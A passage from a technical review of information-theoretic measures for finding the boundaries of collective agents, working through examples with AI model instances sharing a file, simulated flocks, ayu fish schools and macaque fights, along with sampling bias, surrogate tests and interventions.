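The third system has no memory of its own. Its organismal score is positive only because a slow environment keeps pushing it the same way, and the score vanishes once we condition on the environment. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as adaptation, but the score can mislead anyone looking for a collective agent, because agents that each track the same slow signal will look like something that persists. In the last row, the colonial and environmental scores are equal, and Krakauer and colleagues also found them almost impossible to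 tell apart when γ was large.

### Growing the boundary

In an earlier paper with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proposed a search that starts with a small system, moves variables into it from the environment one at a time, and stops when additions no longer improve how well the system predicts its own future. But A* and A can never decrease as the system grows, so the 2020 paper concludes that a precise boundary requires a penalty on size. It does not specify the penalty.

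Suppose two model instances, A and B, share a file. In each round, the file records A's last move, B copies what the file held, and A copies B's last move. Each of these three steps is correct nine times in ten. A third instance, C, works alone and repeats its own last move nine times in ten.

| Candidate | A* (bits) | A* per member (bits) | Weakest cut (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | – |
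| C | 0.531 | 0.531 | – |
| A and B | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.531 |
| A, B and the file | 1.593 | 0.531 | 1.062 |
| A, B, the file and C | 2.124 | 0.531 | 0 |

All four together are the best candidate by A* alone, even though C is unrelated to the others. Dividing A* by the number of members removes the advantage of larger groups but leaves a tie.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied the per-member score to a simulated ecosystem in which species affect one another's reproduction. They ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and scored sampled groups of one to 15 species. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where no stable population survives, single species scored highest. They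 also ran a version in which every species affected every other equally, and found no organisation beyond pairs. This makes it unlikely that groups scored higher just because they were larger.

Dividing by size also penalises duplication. Suppose two agents always make the same move as each other and repeat their previous move nine times in ten. The pair carries 0.531 bits, or 0.266 per agent, but either agent alone also carries 0.531 bits, so the search would select one agent rather than the pair.

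### Searching for the weakest cut

The last column of the table comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. In a simple version of its search, the investigator cuts a candidate into pieces and applies the older measure of integrated information from the previous section:

Φ = I(X;X′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ′),

where X is the candidate's present state and the Xᵢ are the states of the pieces. This is the predictive information that the cut destroys. The investigator tries every cut, keeps the lowest Φ, and chooses the candidate for which this lowest value is highest.

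Cutting B off from A and the file destroys 1.062 of the 1.593 bits, and the other two-way cuts destroy the same amount. When C is added, cutting it off destroys nothing, so the search draws the boundary around A, B and the file.

Searching for the boundary takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, and that count covers only the candidates. Testing every two-way cut of every candidate takes 28,501 calculations for ten agents, 1.7 billion for twenty and about 4 × 10²³ for fifty. Each calculation also needs the joint distribution of the whole candidate, and a log may be far too short to estimate it, as with the guessing game.

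Like Ψ, Φ subtracts duplicated information more than once, so it is −0.531 bits for the two agents that always make the same move. Rajpal and colleagues used the corrected version, which adds the shared information back. This raises the two agents' score to zero, so the search treats them as unintegrated.

All of these searches assume a fixed set of columns. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, instead looks for patterns that extend through time and may occupy different variables at different moments. A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, Biehl divides the pattern's probability by the product of the parts' probabilities and takes the logarithm, then keeps the lowest value across all divisions. This avoids having to match boundaries from one round to the next, which becomes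 ambiguous when two entities collide. But the calculation is infeasible for large systems without approximations, and Biehl notes that soap bubbles also meet the condition.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from everything outside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for reasoning about networks of causes. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts his burglar alarm example. The blanket of "something moved in the house" consists of its possible causes (a burglar or a cat), its effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (a power surge). Once we know all of these, we learn nothing more about whether anything moved from a neighbour's call about the alarm.

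The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. In his version, a blanket has sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. A group would then have the same kind of boundary as a cell.

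One difficulty is that researchers use two definitions of a Markov blanket. One forbids direct influence between inside and outside, and the other requires the two to be statistically independent, given the blanket, over the long run. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves that neither definition implies the other. Its counterexamples use continuous systems with noise, but simple agents also work. If B copies A's last coin flip while A flips again, A directly influences B, yet their states in any one round are independent. If A and B both copy last round's feedback, and the feedback is a new coin flip each round, neither agent influences the other, but their moves always match, so they are dependent even given the current feedback.

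In the shared-file example, the states of A, B, C and the file in any one round are independent over a long run, so every possible boundary passes the statistical test. The influence test is stricter, but it still allows A, B or the file to be the inside, with the other two as its blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists as a standard complaint that many interesting systems have many blankets. Critics also object that finding a blanket depends on modelling choices, and that blankets fit poorly where a system exchanges matter with its surroundings.

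Even an undisputed blanket would not show that it contains an agent. According to the free energy principle, the inside of a blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of the outside. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample to the lemma behind this claim and conclude that neither definition of a blanket guarantees such inference, though they leave open whether the general idea can be repaired. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but none refutes the principle.

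Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a "Pearl blanket", a feature of a model that helps with inference, from a "Friston blanket", a physical boundary in the world. They argue that a Friston blanket requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply. A commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), adds that loose definitions blur the difference between observing and intervening, and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

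Defenders have answered in several ways. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replaces the two categories with a continuum. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* lets blankets move and change over time, which helps with systems that gain and lose parts. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to the charge that some systems, such as candle flames, have no blanket by arguing that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have one, if we allow "soft" blankets that are not completely sealed. That may protect the scope of the free energy principle, but it weakens blankets as a test for agents, because finding one around a group would then be little evidence that the group is an agent.

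### Exact copies

Agents that start out identical can come to behave differently. *Community First Theory* reports that genetically uniform cells of the microbe *Tetrahymena* sort themselves into differently related groups, with some cells coupled to others and some independent or closed to outside information. An investigator can tell such cells apart by their behaviour, but can't do this for two instances of a language model with the same prompt and history if the software always picks the most likely next word. The records of the two instances match exactly and don't show whether they are linked.

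*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, posted 24 November 2026) starts from the problem of finding where a collective agent begins and ends. Its theory covers deterministic systems, mainly cellular automata. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces one piece of data from another, so it applies to a single history and doesn't need probabilities over many histories. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction.

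An individual, in this theory, consists of one or more lineages. A lineage is a series of regions, one per time step, that meets two conditions for some threshold of k bits:

1. Each region's contents determine the next region's contents, and the reverse, to within k bits.
2. If an experimenter replaces the contents of a region, then for at least three quarters of the possible replacements, someone who sees only the later region can work out what the replacement was, to within k bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region.

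Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if changes pass between them, directly or through other lineages. Exact copies are therefore distinct individuals when changing one does not affect the other.

Doubrovinski proves that a record of a system's history is not enough to determine where a collective agent begins and ends. In one pair of systems, the rules differ but the histories are identical, with two copies of a pattern staying still forever. Under the first rule, nothing ever moves. Under the second, one component of every cell's state shifts to the right at each step, but the history shows no movement because that component happens to be empty. If an experimenter changes the left copy, the change reaches the right copy only under the second rule.

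A list of which interventions affect what isn't enough to identify an individual either. In both systems of another pair, a pattern moves steadily to the right, and the same interventions make a difference in the same places. Only the first system preserves an individual, because its rule carries every change forward intact, while the second system's rule compresses each change to one bit per cell.

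The theory also determines when an individual splits. Under a rule that makes each cell 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours were 1 at the previous step, a square pattern q cells wide splits into four individuals by step q. At every later step that is a power of two, each of the four regions contains an exact copy of the original pattern.

Doubrovinski proposes a boundary test called autonomy, which selects regions where changes inside carry over fully to the region's successor but changes just outside barely affect it. The parity rule has no preferred boundaries, so every region of the same shape gets the same result. Doubrovinski thinks the test would select something useful only in a system with membranes that repair themselves, and has not yet constructed one.

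### A pool of identical instances

Suppose ten instances of one model answer customer emails. Each reads a shared file before replying and may add a note to it afterwards. A scheduler starts instances when the queue grows and stops them when it shrinks, so none of Monday's instances is still running on Friday.

Krakauer and colleagues' measures compare the same variables from one step to the next, so the investigator first needs variables that persist when instances are replaced, such as ten numbered slots. Without a penalty for size, A* favours including everything on record, even the email queue. With the per-member score, the notes file may score highest by itself. Suppose the file keeps its content nine times in ten, and each instance only reads the file, follows it nine times in ten and remembers nothing else. The file alone scores 0.531 bits. Adding one instance raises the total to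 0.742 bits but lowers the score per member to 0.371 bits, and adding all ten lowers the score per member to 0.091 bits.

A search for the weakest cut, by contrast, should group the file with the instances that both read and write it, as it did with A and B. This requires the file to have its own column. If the instances communicate only through the file, a note may take one round to write and another to read, so a search with a lag of one round and no column for the file can report ten separate units.

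The blanket test can identify more than one boundary. The file, the incoming emails and the outgoing replies together form a blanket around each instance, because the instances affect one another only through them. The emails and replies also form a blanket around the whole pool. Both boundaries are legitimate, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

Doubrovinski's approach suggests an experiment in which the experimenter changes one fact in an instance's conversation and checks where the change turns up later. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the experimenter would have to fix the random seeds or repeat the run many times, and the theorems for cellular automata would not automatically apply.

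The result depends on how much detail the notes contain. If an instance writes down every detail, a change to its conversation reaches its successors, and the pool counts as one individual that persists even when all its members are replaced. If the instance writes only a one-line summary, most changes to a long conversation are lost when the instance ends. Changes to the notes file would still reach every later instance that reads it, so the continuing individual would be the file and whichever instances are using it.

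The operator could also copy the whole pool, file included, to a second data centre. The two files might be identical for a while, but a note written in one would not reach the other, so by Doubrovinski's definition there would be two individuals from the moment of copying.

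## Ruling out false scores

An investigator can choose the members, the lag and the macro variable and still get a score unrelated to coordination. The record may be too short for a good estimate, or the measure may give high values to agents that never interact, however long the record is.

### Sampling bias

Short records make mutual information look higher than it is. Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" by flipping a coin, so their present moves carry no information about their next ones. In ten rounds, "both high" might happen to come up twice and be followed by "both low" each time. The plug-in estimate, which uses observed frequencies as the true probabilities, would then be above zero even though the true value is zero. The estimate can never be negative, so no underestimates cancel the overestimates.

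If the present state has r possible values, the next state has s, and the record contains N transitions from one round to the next, the average excess is approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For two agents with two moves each, r and s are both 4, so the excess is 9/(2N ln 2) bits, or 0.65 bits at 10 transitions and 0.065 bits at 100. With three bins per agent instead of two, r and s are both 9, and the excess at 100 transitions rises to 0.46 bits.

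Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found that this bias is much larger for the synergy atom of a PID than for the redundancy atom. The formula helps explain why. One agent's move has only two values, so the estimate of its information about the pair's next state has an excess of 3/(2N ln 2). Synergy minus redundancy equals the joint information minus the information each agent carries alone, so its excess is (9 − 3 − 3)/(2N ln 2), whichever redundancy function the investigator uses. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that averaging over many recordings reduces random error but not the bias.

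Ψ is biased in the opposite direction. With a two-valued macro variable and ten agents that each have two moves, Ψ is one mutual information term minus ten others, and each term is too high by 1/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of transitions. At 10 transitions, Ψ is therefore about 0.65 bits too low. The same short log can show pairwise synergy that isn't there and hide a positive Ψ.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts an estimate of the excess, usually based on the number of table cells with at least one observation. It works badly in very short records, because ten transitions can fill at most ten of the pair's 16 cells. For two coin-flippers, ten transitions fill 7.6 cells on average, and the correction removes only about 0.08 bits.

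Jeffreys' correction, which Riedl uses for his main estimates, adds half an observation to every cell. This pulls the table towards independence, which helps only if the agents are independent. Suppose each of the pair's four states always leads to its own distinct next state, so the present state carries 2 bits of information about the next one. After 12 transitions, three from each state, the corrected estimate is 0.64 bits.

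A Gaussian model has fewer parameters to estimate. It uses four correlations to describe how two agents' present values relate to their next values, so the excess falls to about 4/(2N ln 2), or 0.29 bits at 10 transitions. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) calculate what percentage of the joint information is bias, then reduce synergy by that percentage. The corrected values were close to the true values in their simulations, but they call the method heuristic. If synergy has more than its share of the bias, as Lorenz and colleagues found, this correction may remove too little. A Gaussian model also misses a conserved parity completely, because parity leaves every correlation between agents at zero.

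Another option is to avoid binning the guesses. *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (Barà, Antonacci and colleagues, 2024) estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The method suits a target with few values, such as the feedback "too high" or "too low", and sources with many, such as two agents' guesses. With 300 observations of simulated logic gates, the estimates followed the true values well, though the joint information and the synergy showed the clearest bias.

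Autocorrelation makes false scores larger. Two unrelated agents that each repeat their last move with probability 0.9 produce long runs of the same move, and a few chance overlaps between runs look like agreement. Their chance mutual information averages about 4.6 times that of two agents flipping coins over the same number of rounds. The Miller–Madow formula assumes independent observations, so it does not correct for this increase.

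### High scores without interaction

With an endless record of the same two agents, A and B, estimation is no longer a problem. The agents still never interact. As before, each agent's move carries 0.531 bits of information about the pair's next state, all of it about that agent's own next move, and the two moves together carry 1.062 bits.

Minimum mutual information therefore gives a redundancy of 0.531 bits and no unique information, so the synergy is 1.062 − 0.531 = 0.531 bits. I_min gives the same result, because each agent's move provides 0.9 log₂1.8 + 0.1 log₂0.2 = 0.531 bits of specific information about every possible next state. As with the two independent coins earlier, both functions treat equal amounts of information as the same information. Bertschinger et al.'s measure counts each agent's 0.531 bits as unique and gives zero synergy.

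An investigator can calculate the lowest and highest synergy that non-negative atoms allow, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, treat these bounds as the part of the answer that does not require choosing a measure. For A and B, the synergy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.531 bits, so the data do not establish that there is any.

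Cutting a link between agents can raise the score. If B always makes the same move as A, and both repeat their last move nine times in ten, the pair carries 0.531 bits and so does each agent alone. The synergy is then zero, but it rises to 0.531 bits once the agents act separately. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated random walkers, where synergy made up a smaller share of the total information as the coupling grew stronger. When the researchers intervened on the walkers, the share rose with the coupling instead. They conclude that synergy under minimum mutual information is closer to a measure of complementarity than of interaction.

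A different redundancy function will not rescue Ψ. Let the macro variable V be the parity of the two agents' moves, meaning whether they match. V keeps its value if both agents repeat or both switch, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It therefore carries 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits about its next value V′. A's move alone carries nothing about V′, because B's next move is equally likely to match or not, and the same goes for B's move. So

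Ψ = 0.320 − 0 − 0 = 0.320 bits.

Every PID with non-negative atoms gives A and B 0.320 bits of synergy about V′. The synergy is real, but two persistent habits produced it without any interaction.

Averages have the same problem, and they are a more usual thing to track than parity. Suppose two agents move independently, and each one's position is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with its next position. Their average position carries 1.198 bits of information about the next average, and each agent's position carries 0.375 bits about the next average, so Ψ is 0.449 bits. Couture (2026) found in *Telling coordination from coincidence* that Ψ for the average position of simulated walkers was highest with no coupling and became negative as coupling grew. In his flocking simulations, agents that ignored one another scored higher than coordinated flocks.

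### What each surrogate removes

Surrogate data are recorded data that an investigator has shuffled or shifted to destroy one kind of dependence. If the original score is no higher than the surrogate scores, the destroyed dependence was not responsible for it. Four kinds are relevant here:

- A round shuffle puts the rounds in random order. It destroys everything that links one round to the next.
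- An identity shuffle reassigns the moves among the agents at random within each round. It keeps the group's total and destroys any lasting roles.
- A joint block shuffle cuts the record into short blocks and reorders them, moving all the agents together. It keeps the relations within a block and destroys longer ones.
- A time shift moves each agent's whole record by a different number of rounds, with the end wrapping around to the start. It keeps each agent's own habits and destroys the alignment between agents.

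The table compares the uncoupled pair with a coupled pair, which moves at random but keeps its parity with probability 0.9. The values are for long records, with blocks of two rounds. I_min and minimum mutual information give the same synergy.

| Data | Uncoupled pair: synergy (bits) | Uncoupled pair: Ψ (bits) | Coupled pair: synergy and Ψ, each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
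| Round shuffle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity shuffle | 0.425 | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| Joint block shuffle | 0.144 | 0.075 | 0.119 |
| Time shift | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0 |

Only the time shift distinguishes the coupled pair from the uncoupled pair. It eliminates the coupled pair's scores but leaves the uncoupled pair's scores unchanged, which shows that the latter are false. An identity shuffle cannot detect a conserved parity, because parity does not depend on which agent made which move. The shuffle does lower the uncoupled pair's synergy, because each agent's persistence counts as a kind of role.

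Riedl uses the joint block shuffle, with blocks of two rounds, to correct his scores for bias by subtracting the median shuffled score from the observed one. The uncoupled pair would pass this test by 0.531 − 0.144 = 0.387 bits, because half of its round-to-round transitions cross a block boundary and lose their persistence. Riedl's main text describes time shifts that preserve individual dynamics, but the procedure in his appendix reorders all agents' rounds jointly. A positive result against that null is evidence of structure over time, which a single agent's habits can produce.

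Time shifts also have limits. A pair recorded for 15 rounds has only 14 shifts to compare with the original, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/15. Agents in a guessing game also narrow their guesses as they learn, and a shift that lines up one agent's third round with another's tenth removes this shared trend along with any interaction. The investigator can avoid this by assembling virtual groups from agents that played in different games and matching their rounds by number. Couture similarly permutes trials within the same experimental condition. Because a link can lower synergy as well as raise it, the investigator should look for differences in both directions.

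### Common drivers

A time shift also breaks each agent's alignment with anything that drives the whole group. If ten agents respond to the same feedback, their original score can exceed the scores of all shifted versions even though no agent responds to another. Conditioning on the feedback helps if the log contains it. Riedl instead builds a baseline from simulated agents that all perform the same fixed binary search, then analyses how the real guesses differ from it. This removes the swings that such a search produces, but not every other similarity in how copies of a model might react.

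Couture's measure, the interaction share, compares the real group with a model of the same members without any interaction, which he calls its twin. It is the fraction of the twin's error in forecasting a group variable that disappears when the forecast uses the real group's behaviour instead. For the sum of interchangeable members, forecast linearly one step ahead from the latest value,

S = (ρ_g − ρ_m)² / (1 − 2ρ_mρ_g + ρ_m²),

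where S now stands for the interaction share, ρ_m is the correlation between a member's value and its next value, and ρ_g is the same correlation for the sum. Independent members give ρ_g = ρ_m, so the two walkers with a Ψ of 0.449 bits have a share of zero. But a zero share does not prove independence. Couture proves that when every push between two members meets an equal and opposite push, the sum of their positions behaves exactly as it would without interaction.

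The share also cannot distinguish coupling from a hidden common input. Both give the same share if they produce the same values of ρ_m and ρ_g, so Couture concludes that telling them apart requires a record of the causes or an intervention. He analysed an intervention experiment in which a fish swam with a virtual partner that either responded to it or ignored it. The share fell from 0.063 to 0.019 when the partner stopped responding.

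In an equivalent test for the guessing game, an experimenter can give recorded feedback to ten new agents, whose guesses then have no effect on the feedback. If their guesses show as much synergy as those of the group that produced the feedback, reacting to a shared signal is enough to explain the score.

Shared training is harder to condition on because the log has no variable for it. Copies of one model may all guess 25 first and then 12 without any contact. Combining copies from separate games into virtual groups shows how much structure these shared habits produce. Overwriting one agent's guess in many repeated runs also helps, because shared training alone would not make the other agents' later guesses change in response.

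### Synergy in random systems

Large systems may be synergistic by default. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated the O-information of randomly drawn systems. This measure is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. For binary variables, with every possible joint distribution weighted equally, their formula gives an average of −1.6 bits for ten agents, and each further agent lowers the average by about 0.28 bits. Among random Gaussian systems with eight variables, finding one in which redundancy dominated took more than 1,000 draws.

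A negative O-information in a large group is therefore weak evidence of special organisation. It is still not the expected result for agents that ignore one another, since independent agents score exactly zero. Liardi and colleagues leave open whether real systems resemble random ones. Evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because redundancy protects against errors.

Their results for structured systems are more useful for choosing which variables to include. If several agents respond independently to one signal, the O-information of the agents and the signal together is never negative. For the two agents that follow the same feedback nine times in ten, it is +0.320 bits. If the extra variable is instead computed from the agents' independent moves, the O-information is never positive. Adding the group's current error as an eleventh column can therefore make ten unconnected guessers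 look synergistic.

Groups are also hard to compare because the balance of synergy and redundancy changes with the total amount of information. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a target is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus noise. At the lowest noise level, the sources carry 2 bits about the target, of which 56% is synergy as measured by minimum mutual information. With 100 times the noise variance, they carry 0.10 bits, of which 26% is synergy. The share changes even though the sources combine in the same way, so dividing by the total information does not make the two cases comparable. Raising a language model's temperature could produce a similar shift.

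Their remedy, NuMIT, generates many random systems and adjusts the noise in each until its total mutual information matches the observed system's. The normalised score is the observed synergy's rank among them, so 0.95 means more synergy than 95% of random systems with equally informative sources. In brain recordings of people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin, raw synergy fell along with total information, but the normalised score rose. Liardi and colleagues warn that the result depends on how well the random systems suit the problem. NuMIT also doesn't test whether the parts interact. The uncoupled pair would still have 0.531 bits, and the rank would only show how unusual that amount is.

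### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since a score that fails them may not justify a new experiment.

1. Simulate agents with the same number of rounds, bins and persistence as the real ones, but no interaction. The scores they get show how much of the real score bias and habit can explain.
2. Add a weak link of known strength to the simulation and confirm that the analysis detects it. Couture applies this rule to a related test, which has to find a planted signal worth 5% of the forecast error before its verdict counts.
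3. Recompute the real score from half the rounds. A large change suggests that the estimate still depends on the length of the record.
4. Report the lowest and highest synergy that non-negative atoms allow. Van Santen and colleagues distinguish claims that hold across this whole range from claims that depend on the chosen measure.
5. Compare the score with time-shifted records or virtual groups. Use identity shuffles only to ask about roles.
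6. Condition on every common signal in the log.
7. Intervene, by replaying feedback or overwriting a guess. Van Santen and colleagues note that claims about mechanism always need assumptions from outside the measured distribution, and a controlled intervention gives those assumptions some support.
8. Use NuMIT if the aim is to compare groups whose total information differs.

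## Checking the measures on animal groups

Researchers tried several of these measures on flocks and fish schools before AI agents. Observers can see whether a school turns together or breaks up, so animal groups give researchers some chance of checking a score against behavior they can see, rather than only against another score.

### Simulated flocks

The usual test case is Craig Reynolds's 1987 flocking model. Its simulated birds, or boids, steer towards the centre of the flock, match their neighbours' headings and avoid the nearest neighbour. Rosas and colleagues used the position of the flock's centre as the macro variable V, and found that Ψ was positive only at intermediate strengths of avoidance. Without avoidance, the boids circled a slowly moving centre. Its position was a good predictor of its future position, but the ten boids' separate contributions to that prediction added up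 to even more. With strong avoidance, the boids scattered and the centre became hard to predict.

Sas and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings and random seeds to try their correction, which adds back information that Ψ subtracts too often. Ten boids flew in a square world 200 units wide with joined edges, and each responded to others within 20 units. Sas and colleagues fixed the strengths of aggregation (0.15) and alignment (0.25), set avoidance to 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and ran 20 simulations at each avoidance setting. The parts were the step-to-step changes in each boid's distance from the flock's centre, and the lag was one time step. The table gives mean scores with standard deviations, and includes their results for real fish.

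| Group of ten | Ψ, uncorrected | Ψ, first-order correction | Rank among the flocks after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance (rigid) | −1.39 (1.65) | 0.66 (0.21) | 1 |
| Flock, intermediate avoidance | 0.63 (0.08) | 0.78 (0.08) | 2 |
| Flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 (0.05) | almost unchanged | 3 |
| Schools of ayu | −0.01 (0.14) | 0.98 (0.19) | – |

The first-order correction adds nine times the information that all ten boids share. It raised the rigid flocks' score by 2.05, so each of those boids carried at least 0.23 units of information about the centre's next position, compared with about 0.016 in the intermediate flocks. The rigid flocks' score was therefore negative largely because their boids carried the same information, as Rosas and colleagues had suspected.

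The full correction is more awkward, because it moved the rigid flocks from last place to first. Sas and colleagues call this unexpected and interpret it as emergence driven by redundancy, but they want a finer search of the settings before drawing a firm conclusion. A more mundane explanation is that, after full correction, the centre only has to predict its own future better than the best single boid does, which should be easy when the flock is a slowly drifting cyclone.

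This reversal weakens the case that Ψ measures emergence. The peak at intermediate avoidance had seemed to support Ψ because it matched an earlier measure by Seth and the common view that the most interesting flocks lie between order and disorder. If the peak counted in favour of Ψ, its disappearance should count against the more complete version. But nobody has an independent ranking of the three flocks, so we can't use the simulations to determine which version is right. The simulations do show that the estimators respond to redundancy as their formulas imply.

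The three settings also leave out boids that ignore one another. Such agents scored higher on Ψ than coordinated flocks in Couture's simulations, so a positive Ψ alone doesn't demonstrate flocking.

The way Sas and colleagues processed the positions may also break the requirement that the parts determine V. If a flock flies straight ahead without changing shape, no boid's distance from the centre changes, so all ten recorded values are zero regardless of where the centre is or where it is going. The centre could then get a positive Ψ for the same reason as the clock in the earlier example.

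### Ten ayu in a tank

The real fish were ayu, or sweetfish, a Japanese species. Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues filmed schools of ten from above in water 15 cm deep for *Information structure of heterogeneous criticality in a fish school* (2024). Sas and colleagues analysed the first 10,000 frames, a little over eight minutes, of each of six recordings. They expected a positive Ψ for every school because they thought the fish resembled the intermediate simulated flock.

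The average Ψ was −0.01 before the first-order correction and 0.98 after it, so the prediction failed for the original Ψ and succeeded for the corrected one. Δ, the test for downward causation, was −1.28 before correction and −1.10 after. The algebra justifies the correction independently, and Sas and colleagues did not invent it just to rescue this result. However, they thought the schools were emergent in the first place because of how the fish looked.

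Two analyses of data from this experiment also describe the schools differently. Sas and colleagues found that all ten fish shared much more information about the centre than the additional information shared by smaller groups, and took this as support for the idea that schooling is egalitarian. Niizato and colleagues found that integrated information, Φ, was highest at the critical state, the border between order and disorder, and that subgroups differed in how critical they were. University of Tsukuba's *Optimal Decision-Making in an Ayu Fish School via a Flexible System* describes these differences as a division of roles, in which some fish overreact to stimuli while less responsive ones act as hubs for the school's information. The two analyses measure different things, so both could be correct. Removing a supposed hub fish and watching how the school changes would test more directly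 whether that fish has a role.

### Integrated information in smaller schools

In *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) asked whether a school changes in kind as it gains members. They filmed 13 schools of two to five ayu for 10 to 15 minutes each, in a tank three metres square. In the main analysis, they coded a fish as ON when it had another fish within a set distance and inside its field of view, and as OFF otherwise.

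They used these records to estimate a table of transitions between the school's states. They then computed a more elaborate version of Φ than the one in the section on boundaries. It treats all past states as equally likely, replaces one part's influence on the rest with noise, and measures how much the school's causal structure changes under the least damaging cut. They made these interventions in the estimated table, without disturbing the fish.

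| Fish in the school | Mean Φ, with a 36° blind spot | Mean Φ, without a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 1.470 | 0.391 |

Including a blind spot lowered Φ in schools of two and three fish but raised it in schools of four and five. Mutual information and transfer entropy did not show this change between three and four fish. In schools of four and five with a blind spot, Φ was lower when exactly one fish was OFF than when all were ON, and the OFF fish was at the front 94% of the time. Without a blind spot, the OFF fish was at the front 13% of the time in schools of four and 21% in schools of five. Niizato and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of leadership.

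The coding alone could produce most of that match. If a fish can't see directly behind it, and the distance limit is generous, the fish is coded OFF only when all the others are behind it. A fish in that position is very likely to be at the front, whether or not any others are following it.

Niizato and colleagues simulated fish with no coupling and expected Φ to be zero, but it was positive and rose with group size. They suggest that this happened because Φ also rises with size in randomly generated systems, and because the coding creates dependence between fish that ignore each other. If A is within a set distance of B, then B is within the same distance of A, so without a blind spot a single fish can never be ON alone. An increase in Φ with school size is therefore weak evidence of integration. The break between three and four fish is more interesting, but the paper is inconsistent about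 whether it also appears in simulations. Niizato and colleagues report in the results that coupled boids lacked the break, but write in the discussion that they had it.

Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) followed up with *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis*, analysing the same schools with time steps from 1/24 of a second to one second. They classified the four school sizes as chasing, fission–fusion, leadership and interactive systems. The differences between interactions seemed to fade at longer steps. They also left out each fish's link to its own past, partly because the weakest cut had matched leadership less well when they included it. Choosing a setting for that reason makes any later match with leadership less convincing.

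### Who turns first

Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*, studied collective U-turns, which they could identify without any information measure. They put groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped channel 10 cm wide, where a school can only keep going or turn back. Ten one-hour trials gave 455 U-turns.

Crosato and colleagues calculated transfer entropy at each moment instead of averaging it over the recording. The local value for one fish's influence on another's predictability is

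log₂[ p(next move | own past, neighbour) / p(next move | own past) ].

Suppose a fish's past alone implies a 10% chance of the turn it then makes. If observing a neighbour that has already turned raises this to 40%, the local value is +2 bits. If observing a neighbour that has not turned lowers it to 5%, the value is −1 bit, because the neighbour misled the observer.

Fish that had already turned were informative about those still turning, and fish that had not yet turned were misinformative. The first fish to turn was only informative about the others, and the last was only misinformative. Average transfer entropy can't be negative, so it would have hidden the misinformative effects. The best lag was 0.12 seconds, which may reflect the fish's reaction time.

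This is a better check than the flocks provide because the video independently shows which fish turned first. It still tests only prediction, not causation, as Crosato and colleagues stress. A similar sequence could occur if a light swept around the channel and each fish turned when the light reached it. The researchers also analysed only pairs of fish, so their method would miss synergy among several neighbours.

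A shared environment can produce synergy too. Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior*, modelled three variables that never interact but receive the same random shocks. They prove that if each variable's sensitivity to the shocks is constant, the O-information can't be negative, so synergy can't outweigh redundancy. If the sensitivities change over time, the O-information can become negative. Suppose one fish responds to disturbances throughout a trial, a second only early on and a third only later. The second and third respond to none of the same disturbances, but together they provide more information about the first than the sum of what each provides alone. Fish that get used to a noisy laboratory at different rates might have sensitivities that change in the way this requires.

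### Groups with a known function

Jessica Flack, David Krakauer, Bryan Daniels and their colleagues studied fights in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (2010) analysed the 48 socially mature members, simulating possible rules for joining a fight and comparing the results with the recorded fights. The rules that fitted best were triadic, meaning that a monkey's decision depended on a pair of others rather than on each one separately. A synergy score might detect this dependence, but it wouldn't identify the rule.

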